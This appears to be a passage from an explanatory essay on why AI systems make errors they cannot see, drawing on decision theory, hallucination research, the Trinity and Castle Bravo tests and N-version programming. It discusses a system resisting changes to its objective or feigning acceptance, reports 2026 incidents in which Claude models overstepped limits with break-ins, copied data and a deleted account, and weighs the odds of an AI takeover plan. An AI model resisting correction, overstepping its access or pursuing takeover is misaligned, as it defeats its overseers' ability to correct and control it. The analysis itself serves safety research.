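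Suppose a plan gains a system 10 units, carries a 1% chance of losing it 100, and carries a 5% chance of costing outsiders 10,000. By an objective that leaves the outsiders out, the plan is worth

$$10 - 0.01 \times 100 = 9.$$

Counting everyone, it is worth

$$10 - 0.01 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 10{,}000 = -491.$$

A system that calculates perfectly will therefore carry it out.

The system also has no reason to find out how dangerous the plan is to others. Information is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. If $U(a,s)$ is the value of choosing action *a* when a study gives result *s*, the most a system should pay for the study is

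$$V = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a U(a,s)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\left[U(a,s)\right],$$

which is the value of choosing after seeing the result minus the value of choosing before. Suppose the system does not yet know the 5% figure, and thinks that a 5% risk to outsiders and no risk at all are equally likely. The plan is worth 9 to it in both cases and doing nothing is worth 0, so no result could change its choice and *V* is zero. If the study cost 1, paying for it would only reduce the gain to 8. Someone who counted the outsiders' losses in full would pay up to 4.5, because the study would let them go ahead when the plan was safe and drop it when it was not.

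The same system would have an incentive to learn about risks to itself. A reliable forecast of whether it was about to lose 100 would be worth 0.9 on average, since one time in a hundred the system could use it to avoid a net loss of 90.

The grid AI's switching wears out the neighbours' motors, but it has no incentive to ask for a meter at the border, so it doesn't detect the damage. In the 2026 incidents, Claude models explained away evidence they already had, but a system that loses nothing from an error may never collect evidence of it.

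A small amount of concern for outsiders does more to prevent known harms than to uncover unknown ones. If a system gave outsiders' losses 2% of the weight of its own and knew the 5% figure, it would value the plan at 9 − 10, or −1, and decline it. But if it thought the plan was just as likely to be safe, it would value the plan at 4 and go ahead. The study would be worth only 0.5 to the system, so it would not run one that required resources worth 1.

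Outsiders' losses can also matter to a system indirectly, if the outsiders can respond. The neighbouring region might stop selling spare power to the grid AI. An AI that needs people to run power stations and make computer chips would lose a great deal by killing them. This protection weakens as the AI depends less on people, and it doesn't cover damage that nobody can trace to its source.

### Companies that profit from risks to others

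Developers and organisations that deploy AI can have the same incentives as the system in the example. The grid company described earlier gained £4.5 million over 100 days, despite five bad ones. If each bad day also cost households and hospitals £3 million, the company's gain would not change, but the company, households and hospitals together would be £10.5 million worse off.

Courts can make a company pay for damage, but they cannot collect more than it has. Suppose a company worth £100 million can earn £10 million from a project with a 5% chance of doing £10 billion of damage. The expected damage is £500 million, but the company can lose at most £100 million, so its expected liability is only £5 million and the project still looks profitable. If the law required the company to insure against the full £10 billion, an insurer would charge at least £500 million, and the company would drop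 the project.

None of this requires bad intentions. A company's managers may dislike the risk but take it because they expect a rival to if they don't. They may also never commission the study that would reveal the risk, for the same reason that the system in the example would not.

### Errors that training does not penalise

A system can also have no incentive to avoid an error because of how its developers scored it. Language models often state plausible falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

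One argument is that the first stage of training would produce some of these errors even if every statement in the training data were true. That stage rewards a model for giving each piece of text about the same probability as it has in the data. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match the data badly.

Kalai and colleagues prove a link between generating false statements and failing to recognise them. They imagine using the model to sort a mixture, half true statements and half randomly chosen plausible errors, by whether it gives each one more than a certain probability. Then

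$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err<sub>sort</sub> is the share of the mixture it sorts wrongly, $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration. The last two terms are often small. When they are, a model that sorts 10% of the mixture wrongly will generate falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

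Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the total probability of items not yet seen. For a perfectly calibrated model with a billion training examples, the exact lower bound in this case is 18.9%.

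Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the tests on which developers compete discourage this. Most of them give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has confidence *p* in an answer, its expected score is *p* for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so guessing maximizes its score however low *p* is.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time. On average, the model that guesses scores 76 and gives 24 false answers, while the other scores 70 and gives none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower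 than a fair answer that contains false statements.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule of the penalty experiments described earlier, with the penalty worked out from the threshold. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

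which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3 | −1 |

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the guesser's score in the example falls from 76 to 52, and the honest model scores higher. Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.

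Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little effect if nearly every other test still rewarded guessing. One model could be best at every threshold if the threshold were stated, whereas an unstated penalty forces a developer to choose between a model that guesses more and one that is more cautious. A search engine would not solve the problem, because a model would still gain by guessing when its search found nothing.

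Their argument explains why current scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination would fall if the scoring changed. The penalty experiments give some reason for doubt, since the models mostly ignored the penalty in the prompt. A better scoring rule gives training something to reinforce, but the model must still learn to estimate *p*. The rule also treats all errors on a question as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect the harm an error would do, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user.

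The same logic applies to actions. An agent rewarded only for capturing a flag gets nothing for stopping, even for a good reason, so it has an incentive to continue as long as it has any chance of success. The exercises that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's training would have rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, which is equivalent to giving credit for "I don't know".

### Errors in the objective itself

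A very capable system would probably repair many of its own faults without being told to. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. He calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a system will treat any irrationality in itself as an opportunity to improve. On this account, the grid AI would correct its overconfident forecasts and look for the cause when household batteries behaved unexpectedly.

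But it would make these improvements in order to lose fewer customer-minutes. Omohundro also argues that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and that almost all of them will protect this function from change. Because a system judges by its objective, it can discover that it has pursued the objective badly but has no comparable way to discover that the objective itself is bad.

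The AI cut off the valley because this lost 72,000 customer-minutes, compared with 200,000 for the town. Suppose the operators now propose to count each minute after a household's first hour without power ten times. The valley's 200 homes, without power for six hours, would count as 200 × (60 + 300 × 10), or 612,000, and the AI would cut off the town instead. The operators see this change as correcting an error, but by the AI's present objective it would lose an extra 128,000 customer-minutes each time the same situation arose.

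This holds for any utility function *U* and any proposed replacement *U′*. If $\pi_U$ is the course of action that does best by *U*, and $\pi_{U'}$ the one that does best by *U′*, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_{U'}] \le \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_U].$$

Judged by its current goal, the system can never do better by pursuing a different one. This assumes that nobody reacts to its choice of goal. If the operators threatened to replace the AI with an older and worse controller, accepting the new weights might lose fewer customer-minutes than refusing them. The AI would then have a reason to accept the change or pretend to accept it.

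The argument is about systems that consistently maximise one utility function, and it is much less clear how far it applies to current language models. They have no explicit utility function, and *The Hot Mess of AI* argues that developers would need considerable effort to produce a consistent optimiser. Omohundro's definition of a drive also allows that designers could build a system that accepts correction. The argument does show that greater intelligence alone will not make a system willing to accept it.

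### Would a superintelligence treat protest as a sign of error?

The best-known objection to this picture concerns a hypothetical AI that is programmed to make people happy, decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, and carries on even though they beg it to stop. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that no superintelligence could behave like this, because it would know that its reasoning is fallible. It would know that its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, that its information may be out of date and its probabilities wrong, and that it often has to cut a search short, so its conclusion can depend on where it stopped.

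When its programmers protest that the plan conflicts with what they meant, such a system has strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. To ignore that evidence, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they are not, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* argues that a system that dismissed such evidence about the plan would presumably have dismissed evidence throughout its development, and so could hardly have become superintelligent.

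The argument is strong if the AI's objective is to give people what they want. Suppose it begins 99% confident that people want the drip. It thinks there is a 0.1% chance of nearly universal protest if they do, and a 90% chance if they don't. After the protests, the odds that people want the drip are

$$\frac{99}{1} \times \frac{0.001}{0.9} \approx 0.11,$$

which is a probability of about 10%. The AI would drop the plan, and it would have been foolish not to.

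Now suppose that the AI's objective is to maximise pleasure, measured by activity in certain brain circuits. People would protest about as much whether or not the drip produced the most pleasure, so their protests give the AI almost no evidence about whether it does, which is what the AI's choice depends on. The AI learns that people don't want the drip, but it keeps the same plan because its objective doesn't include what they want.

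Other writers have made this reply to Loosemore. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* agrees that the doctrine is crazy, but denies that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers Loosemore criticises, believes in it. Yudkowsky expects the AI to update its beliefs in response to the protests, but to go ahead with the drip anyway. A commenter on Loosemore's essay imagined programmers who define benevolence with a piece of code, B001. The AI might realise that people meant something else, B002, but nothing in a program that maximises B001 would make it switch.

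Loosemore answered that this only repeats the scenario he had set out to refute. But his argument depends on treating two kinds of error as one. In his scenario, the programmers tell the AI that its reasoning can fail, and that a design error that sets it against their intentions is a perfect example of such a failure. A failure of reasoning is a mistake by the AI's own standard, while the design error is a mistake by the programmers' standard. Knowing that it is fallible therefore gives the AI a reason to recheck whether the drip maximises pleasure, but no reason to stop maximising pleasure.

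People are in a similar position with respect to evolution. Someone may understand that natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, and still use contraception without feeling they have misunderstood anything.

### When understanding what people want is enough

Loosemore's objection holds for a system whose objective refers to what people actually want, and developers may be able to build one. In a public debate, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed an AI that is told to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans. She called it a "fallacy of dumb superintelligence" to suppose that a machine could be smarter than people in every respect and still fail to understand why they had made the request. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* replies that understanding a request does not make a system want to fulfil it, but that developers can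 use that understanding to set the system's goals.

Early researchers mostly ruled out waiting until an AI understood what people value and then directing its goals at that understanding. They thought an AI might improve very quickly and unpredictably once it began to learn, so its goals had to be set before it understood anything. Deep neural networks have turned out to learn more gradually, at least below human level. Developers can therefore pause training when a model has a good idea of what people value but is not yet dangerous, and direct its goals at that idea.

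The essay gives three examples. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a limited set of human judgements that the model extends to new cases using concepts it has already learned. The second is an agent built around a language model, with goals stated in ordinary English that the developer relies on the model to interpret sensibly. The third, proposed by the researcher Steve Byrnes, is an AI that chooses actions using a component that scores its thoughts. Developers would get the AI to think about, say, human flourishing, see which of its internal units were active, and set the scoring component to give those units high scores.

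A grid AI built in one of these ways would treat complaints from the valley as evidence that it had misjudged what people wanted, but only if its goal referred to their wishes and not to some sign of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that must check its plans with the programmers would rewire them before checking. That is a good answer if every action, including the rewiring, must pass the check, but not if the AI is maximising the programmers' approval, because rewiring is one way to increase it.

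The essay also concedes that these methods would align a model only loosely, and only in situations like those in training. Nobody yet knows whether this alignment would survive further learning. Mythos 5's recklessness in the 2026 incidents is a reason for caution, because it shows that a model can recognise a possible harm and go ahead anyway.

Protest has limits even for a system that responds to it perfectly. People can't protest against errors that nobody has noticed, and their protest may come too late, as it would with a pathogen. They may also disagree with each other, since the town's residents would have objected to losing power just as the valley's did.

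### Errors that no feedback reveals

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who moved from cryptography and cryptocurrency to AI safety, has warned for several years that AI may be unusually bad at philosophy and long-range strategy. AI training needs either very large amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and Dai points out that these fields provide neither. Dai also thinks people don't understand well what makes philosophical reasoning succeed, a subject called metaphilosophy, so they would not know what to train for.

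Errors in long-range planning are hard to detect partly because results take so long to arrive. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an AI's predictions are right 80% of the time, as it claims, or only 60%. She needs about 40 results to decide, with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good forecaster and a 10% chance of missing a bad one. If the AI forecasts the next day's electricity demand, she can collect them in about six weeks. If it makes a new 30-year plan for the grid every year, she will have to wait about 70 years, and by then the grid that the early results describe will no longer exist.

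Training cannot reinforce good 30-year plans or discourage bad ones until developers can tell which are which. Until then, it gives an AI no incentive to avoid errors in such a plan, though the AI may have every reason to want the plan to succeed. Developers could score the plan on intermediate results, such as the number of faults in the first two years, but training would then favour plans that do well over two years, including any that do so by putting off maintenance until the third.

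In philosophy, there may never be a result to check an answer against. For example, no measurement will show how many minutes without power in a town are as bad as six hours without power in a valley. Developers can ask people to rate the AI's answers, but if most raters share a mistaken view, training will penalise the model for correct answers. The model would learn to give answers that people find convincing, and neither the model nor the raters would detect the error.

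These problems extend beyond academic philosophy. *Building AIs that do human like philosophy* argues that aligning AI may require a great deal of conceptual research, meaning work that is hard to check with experiments or formal methods. The essay rejects the stronger claim that an AI's values must be exactly right because people will hand it control of everything. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. The worry is that a system could become able to carry out enormous projects before anyone could tell whether it was good at choosing them.

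Few people are working on the problem. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes the views of four acquaintances. One expects making AI philosophically competent to be fairly easy, but has not published the method. Another expects an aligned AI to let people copy human minds onto computers, and would leave the philosophy to the copies. The other two think about the problem or consider it important, but spend most of their time on something else.

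A commenter on the same post objected that good philosophy does get feedback. The commenter argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and that founding a company had resolved more philosophical confusion than thinking in isolation would have. Physicists build particle accelerators to get evidence about deep questions, and the commenter suggested that philosophers might similarly have to build institutions. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would settle and who had settled any that way. The commenter named practical decision-making and a clearer view of one's own values.

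This reply is fair but incomplete. An AI that ran a grid for a year would learn a lot about what blackouts do to people, and might discover that a principle has consequences nobody would accept. But even if it knew all those consequences, that experience would not establish how to weigh the valley against the town.

The commenter also doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy, in which case an AI could hardly get it wrong. Another commenter thought this made the matter more urgent, because if philosophical questions have no right answers for an AI to discover, people need to decide which approaches they endorse before handing the questions over. Otherwise the AI will apply whatever approach its training happened to reward.

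## How severe could such errors be?

An error's severity depends on how much the action affects, how fast the effects spread before someone stops them, whether anyone can undo them, and how many copies of the system make the same mistake. It has little to do with how foolish the mistake was. One wrong digit in a switching command might leave a street dark for ten minutes or cut power to a hospital in midwinter.

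### What makes an error severe

An AI that only advises a power grid's engineers does no damage until one of them acts on its advice. At worst, an AI that operates one region's switches can black out that region, and one that runs the national grid can black out the country. Greater capability tends to increase the possible damage, because people give more control to systems that have done well so far.

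Speed matters because it takes people time to notice an error and respond. If the damage starts at $D_0$, doubles every τ hours, and someone stops it after *T* hours, it reaches

$$D = D_0 \times 2^{T/\tau}.$$

Suppose the grid AI writes a faulty update for its substation computers. The update starts on one computer, and each computer that has it passes it to one more every hour. Stopping the spread after five hours leaves 32 computers to repair, and stopping it after ten leaves 1,024. If the number of affected computers doubled every month instead, the extra five hours would increase it by only about half a per cent.

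Some harm ends once the error is corrected. If an AI cuts off power by opening a switch by mistake, it can restore power by closing the switch. But it cannot restore a burnt-out transformer, and a patient whose ventilator stopped may already have died. Recovery also depends on what else has failed. Most large power stations need electricity from elsewhere to restart, so a blackout that would last hours with help from neighbouring regions may last much longer if those regions have also lost power.

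### How rare errors add up

If each action has a probability *p* of going wrong, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-pn}.$$

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of an error, a million actions produce one error on average. The chance of at least one error is about 63% (37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more).

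| Actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Software can take a million actions quickly. Ten thousand copies of a system that each take 100 actions a day reach that total every day. Most of their errors would do little damage, so the calculation matters mainly for the few kinds of action that could cause a disaster.

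Physicists have misjudged this accumulation even when everyone's survival was at stake. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. The limit of two in a billion per year, mentioned earlier, comes to 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's planned ten years. The group that calculated this limit concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. But at that limit, 500 million years of operation would produce one catastrophe on average, which is again a 63% chance of at least one. The true risk may be far smaller, since the group calculated only an upper bound, but that bound did not support their conclusion that such a long run would be safe.

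Testing usually can't show that an error is rare enough. If each action has a probability *p* of error, the chance of completing *n* actions without one falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A developer would therefore need about three million error-free test actions to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million. To keep the chance of any error in a million actions below 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 100 million, and showing that would take about 300 million error-free tests. Even those tests would be reassuring only if the system met the same conditions in use.

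### When copies share an error

Copies of one model share the same training and gaps in knowledge, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Suppose copies of one AI run 1,000 regional power grids, and each grid has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure this year. The expected number of failed grids is one, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the copies fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one grid fails. If a single shared flaw causes all the failures, there is a 99.9% chance that no grid fails and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail together.

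The average harm can still be much greater if the copies fail together, because each failure makes the others worse. Neighbours can lend power and repair crews to one region without power, but not to a thousand. Suppose that failures in the same year overlap and that harm grows with the square of their number, so that one failed grid causes 1 unit of harm and ten cause 100. The average harm is then about 2 units a year if the copies fail independently and 1,000 units if they fail together.

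A shared flaw also gives less warning. Engineers would see about one independent failure a year and could learn from each, but they would have a 99% chance of going ten years without seeing a failure from the shared flaw. They might reasonably take that as evidence that the system was safe. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, because copies meet different conditions and receive different instructions.

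### Trinity and Castle Bravo

Two American nuclear tests show what can happen when people must rely on calculation because an action is too powerful to try out first. Before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If it heated the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the energy released might make more nuclei fuse, and the reaction might spread around the world.

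The physicist Emil Konopinski and his colleagues concluded that this would not happen. Their surviving report dates from 1946, so the wartime reasoning may have differed in detail. The report compares how fast fusion would add energy to the hot air with how fast the air's electrons would radiate energy away. Where the physicists did not know a quantity, they tended to choose a value that made ignition easier. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided, and that the energy would stay where the reaction released it. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered.

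They were right, but they did not claim certainty. Kent notes that they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and that they recommended further work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore laboratory, confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans could ignite. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with about 20 times its actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

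The public heard a much less reassuring account. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have cancelled the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no basis for such a figure in the analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The physicists on the project did not behave as though the danger was real. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world, hours before it took place.

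The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, two and a half times the designers' best guess, which was 6 megatons according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated American servicemen, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

Ord and colleagues, like most histories, blame the designers' neglect of lithium-7. But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call that explanation false. Researchers at Los Alamos simulated the test with modern programs and found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own programs. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the designers may instead have misjudged how materials behave at extreme temperatures and pressures, but they add that the real reason may never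 be fully understood. Their article describes the new calculations too briefly for outsiders to check them.

The old explanation was believable because the designers did know little about lithium-7, and that gap looked important enough to have caused the failure. On the day of the test, a physicist at Los Alamos published an estimate of how readily fast neutrons turn lithium-7 into tritium, a fusion fuel. His figure, which covered only one form of the reaction, was about a seventh of the modern value. By July the laboratory had a figure close to the modern one.

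The Trinity physicists needed to show only that energy losses would exceed gains, so they could make pessimistic assumptions, and most mistakes would not have changed their conclusion. The designers of Bravo wanted an accurate yield, and an error anywhere in their model could have made the estimate too high or too low. When an AI can choose between them, an argument that an action is safe even under the worst assumptions is much better protection than a best estimate. But such arguments are often unavailable, and they still depend on someone having thought of the right danger.

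People remember the Trinity and Bravo tests because the stakes were so high, so these two cases don't show how often an AI would make similar errors. An advanced AI might consider far more alternatives than Bravo's designers could, but it might also make thousands of such decisions a day with no colleagues to question them. Trinity's good outcome is weak evidence about how careful the physicists were, because nobody would have survived to record the bad one.

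### Routes to catastrophe

The least speculative route to severe harm is a failure of systems on which many people depend, because such systems already fail and engineers understand how one fault leads to the next. Suppose five power lines share a load of 400 megawatts, and each can carry 100. If one fails, the other four can still carry the load. If two fail, the remaining three overload and everyone loses power. If an AI wrongly judged one line fit for use, a single ordinary fault in another could therefore cause a regional blackout, and copies of the AI that shared the mistake could cause blackouts in many regions at once. People would die if water, heating and hospitals failed for weeks. A collapse that threatened humanity as a whole is much more speculative, since it would require failures in many countries that nobody could repair for months or years.

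An engineered organism would spread by itself, and nobody could recall it. An AI might, for instance, design a harmless virus to vaccinate wild animals and wrongly conclude that it could not infect people. If each infected person infects *R* others on average, the chance *q* that an outbreak starting from one case dies out by itself satisfies, in a simple model,

$$q = e^{-R(1-q)}.$$

When *R* is 2, an outbreak from a single case dies out about 20% of the time, while outbreaks from ten separate cases would almost never all die out. A first escape might therefore cause no lasting outbreak and give people false confidence. Natural pandemics show that an organism can cause harm on this scale, but the rest of the scenario is speculative. An AI would need access to a laboratory, the people testing the virus would have to miss the AI's mistake, and the virus would have to be both infectious and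 deadly, though few natural diseases come close to killing everyone.

An AI could also build a successor with a flaw that it fails to notice. If each generation had a 5% chance of introducing an unnoticed flaw into the system's aims, the chance of at least one after ten generations would be about 40%. Later generations might preserve the flaw, because each would judge its own successor by the aims it had inherited. One critic of juggins expects mistakes to almost disappear at extreme levels of capability, but still thinks that the first AGI may be a good engineer and a bad strategist. It might then build a superintelligence whose aims conflict even with its own. Developers already use AI in their research, but this scenario requires them to hand over far more of the work than they have so far. Nobody knows how likely an AI's aims are to change from one generation to the next.

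People might also make a mistaken value permanent. Suppose a government accepts an AI's judgement about how to weigh a ten-minute power cut in a town against a six-hour cut in a valley, and builds the same rule into the systems that distribute money and medical care. If people can revise the rule, a mistake might do harm for a few years. If the systems protect the rule from change, as Omohundro expects goal-seeking systems to do, it could do harm for as long as they last, without any event that people would recognise as an accident. This scenario is more speculative than a blackout, because a system would need lasting control over people who wanted to change the rule. It also assumes that there is a standard by which the value is wrong, which some philosophers would dispute.

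A dangerous physics experiment is the most speculative of these routes. juggins worries that a superintelligence might kill people by getting some very advanced physics wrong, but no known experiment could destroy the world. The best-studied proposal involves strangelets, lumps of hypothetical strange matter. Kent lists five conditions that would all have to hold for a collider to destroy the Earth this way, from the existence of stable strange matter to a runaway reaction that consumed the planet. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing.

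Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle collider could make empty space collapse into a more stable state. They found that natural collisions were considerably more likely to have caused such a collapse in the past than colliders were to cause one in the foreseeable future. That reassurance might not apply to a superintelligence that created conditions found nowhere in nature.

Even a very unlikely catastrophe can be too great a risk if it would kill everyone. Kent multiplies a probability bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ by a world population of six billion and gets up to 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious bound gives up to 60,000. In the first version of their paper, that group wrote that even a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew the remark after Kent objected. He argues that matching existing policy on radiation would require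 a risk no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting the lives of future generations.

### Too much trust in mediocre systems

Even an AI that falls short of superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. One writer imagines a society that replaces its experts with less capable AI because the AI is cheaper and sounds convincing. Officials eventually connect an AI to the nuclear warning system after it passes every simulated test and a chatbot repeatedly assures them that nothing can go wrong. The AI then mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a war.

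The writer does not expect this to happen, because the public would have to accept a great deal of bad service and politicians would have to ignore the resulting anger. But it requires much less of the AI than the other routes do, and it could happen even if the AI had exactly the aims its users wanted. It would also remain possible as AI improved, provided people's trust in it grew faster than its reliability.

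Some of the conditions for severe errors already exist. Lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that ChatGPT invented. An American charity for people with eating disorders replaced its staff with a chatbot, which advised users to lose weight and measure their body fat, and the charity soon withdrew it. An algorithm for choosing which patients should get extra care used past spending as a stand-in for illness, although poorer people spend less when equally sick. A paper in *Science* found that this more than halved the number of Black patients it chose, compared with equally sick white patients. The algorithm had the wrong objective, and it repeated the error for every patient it assessed.

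Trust also makes errors harder to stop. If the grid company dismisses its engineers because the AI rarely needs them, the next error may take days to find instead of hours. By the formula given earlier, that delay adds little to harm that spreads slowly but greatly increases harm that doubles every hour.

### Reasons to expect less severe errors

Small failures may give warning of large ones. Suppose one fault causes minor failures and disasters at random, and the minor ones are *m* times as common. The chance that a minor failure comes first is *m*/(*m* + 1), which is 99% if there are 100 minor failures for every disaster. Engineers have made many technologies safer by fixing faults that minor failures revealed, and this is probably the best reason to expect that most AI errors will not become catastrophes. Early warning is less reliable when copies of an AI share an error, because the first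 failure may already be the large one.

Even after a failure shows that something is wrong, people may respond slowly, or misidentify the cause and leave the real fault in place. After Castle Bravo, Los Alamos quickly got better data on lithium-7, and public anger contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, but the treaty came nine years after the test. If Bates and Chadwick are right, people at the laboratory also came to blame the wrong part of the calculation, and the mistaken explanation lasted for 70 years.

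A cautious system might also avoid powerful actions it could not reverse. The critic who expects mistakes to almost disappear argues that a wise AI would be very patient about building a smarter successor. If the universe lasts another trillion years, a 1,000-year delay uses only a billionth of that time, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of ruin by more than one in a billion. This conclusion depends heavily on how the AI values time. If it valued a result 1% less for each year of delay, waiting ten years would lose almost 10% of the value. An AI that expected a rival to act first, or its operators to replace it, would have even less reason to wait.

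Errors can also protect people from a hostile AI. If a plan to take control has 20 steps that must all work, and each works 90% of the time, the plan works only 12% of the time. A failed attempt might alert people before the next one. But with 99% reliability at each step, the plan would work 82% of the time, so this protection fades as systems improve. A failed plan could also do great harm, for example if the AI had already shut down a country's communications before the rest of the plan failed.

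### How much harm has there been so far?

No documented AI error has come close to these catastrophes. Published accounts of the incidents in which Claude models mistook real systems for a simulation describe break-ins, copied data and a deleted account, but no deaths. The court filings and the helpline affected particular people, and the medical algorithm made care less fair for a large group but did not threaten society as a whole. The wrong prediction at Castle Bravo did more physical harm in a day than any of these incidents.

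The gap is a good reason not to treat the more speculative routes as forecasts. It is weaker evidence that such errors would stay small in future, because the systems involved had limited power. A model that breaks into a company's database by mistake can do only as much damage as access to that database allows, and none of these systems was running a national grid or designing a virus.

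## What can catch or contain errors that a system cannot see in itself?

A second system can catch an error that the first cannot see, provided it does not make the same error. Suppose a checker misses 10% of the errors in the grid AI's switching plans, and the operators add another checker that also misses 10%. The share of errors that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}).$$

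If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If the errors that fool the first checker also tend to fool the second, so that the second misses 60% of them, 6% get past both. The second checker is still worth having, because the first alone would let 10% through. But operators who assumed independence would expect 10 of every 1,000 errors to go undetected, when the actual number would be 60.

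### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Long before language models, software engineers tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority output. This makes the system much more reliable only if the versions fail on different inputs.

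In the best-known test, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two American universities wrote the same program for a simulated anti-missile system. The program checked radar data against 15 geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had passed several million tests.

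Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

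About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Three points lie on a line when they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student covered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing may remove individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. They didn't conclude that the method was useless, and they warned that one small program might not represent others.

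*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The study used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though different agents had written them in different languages.

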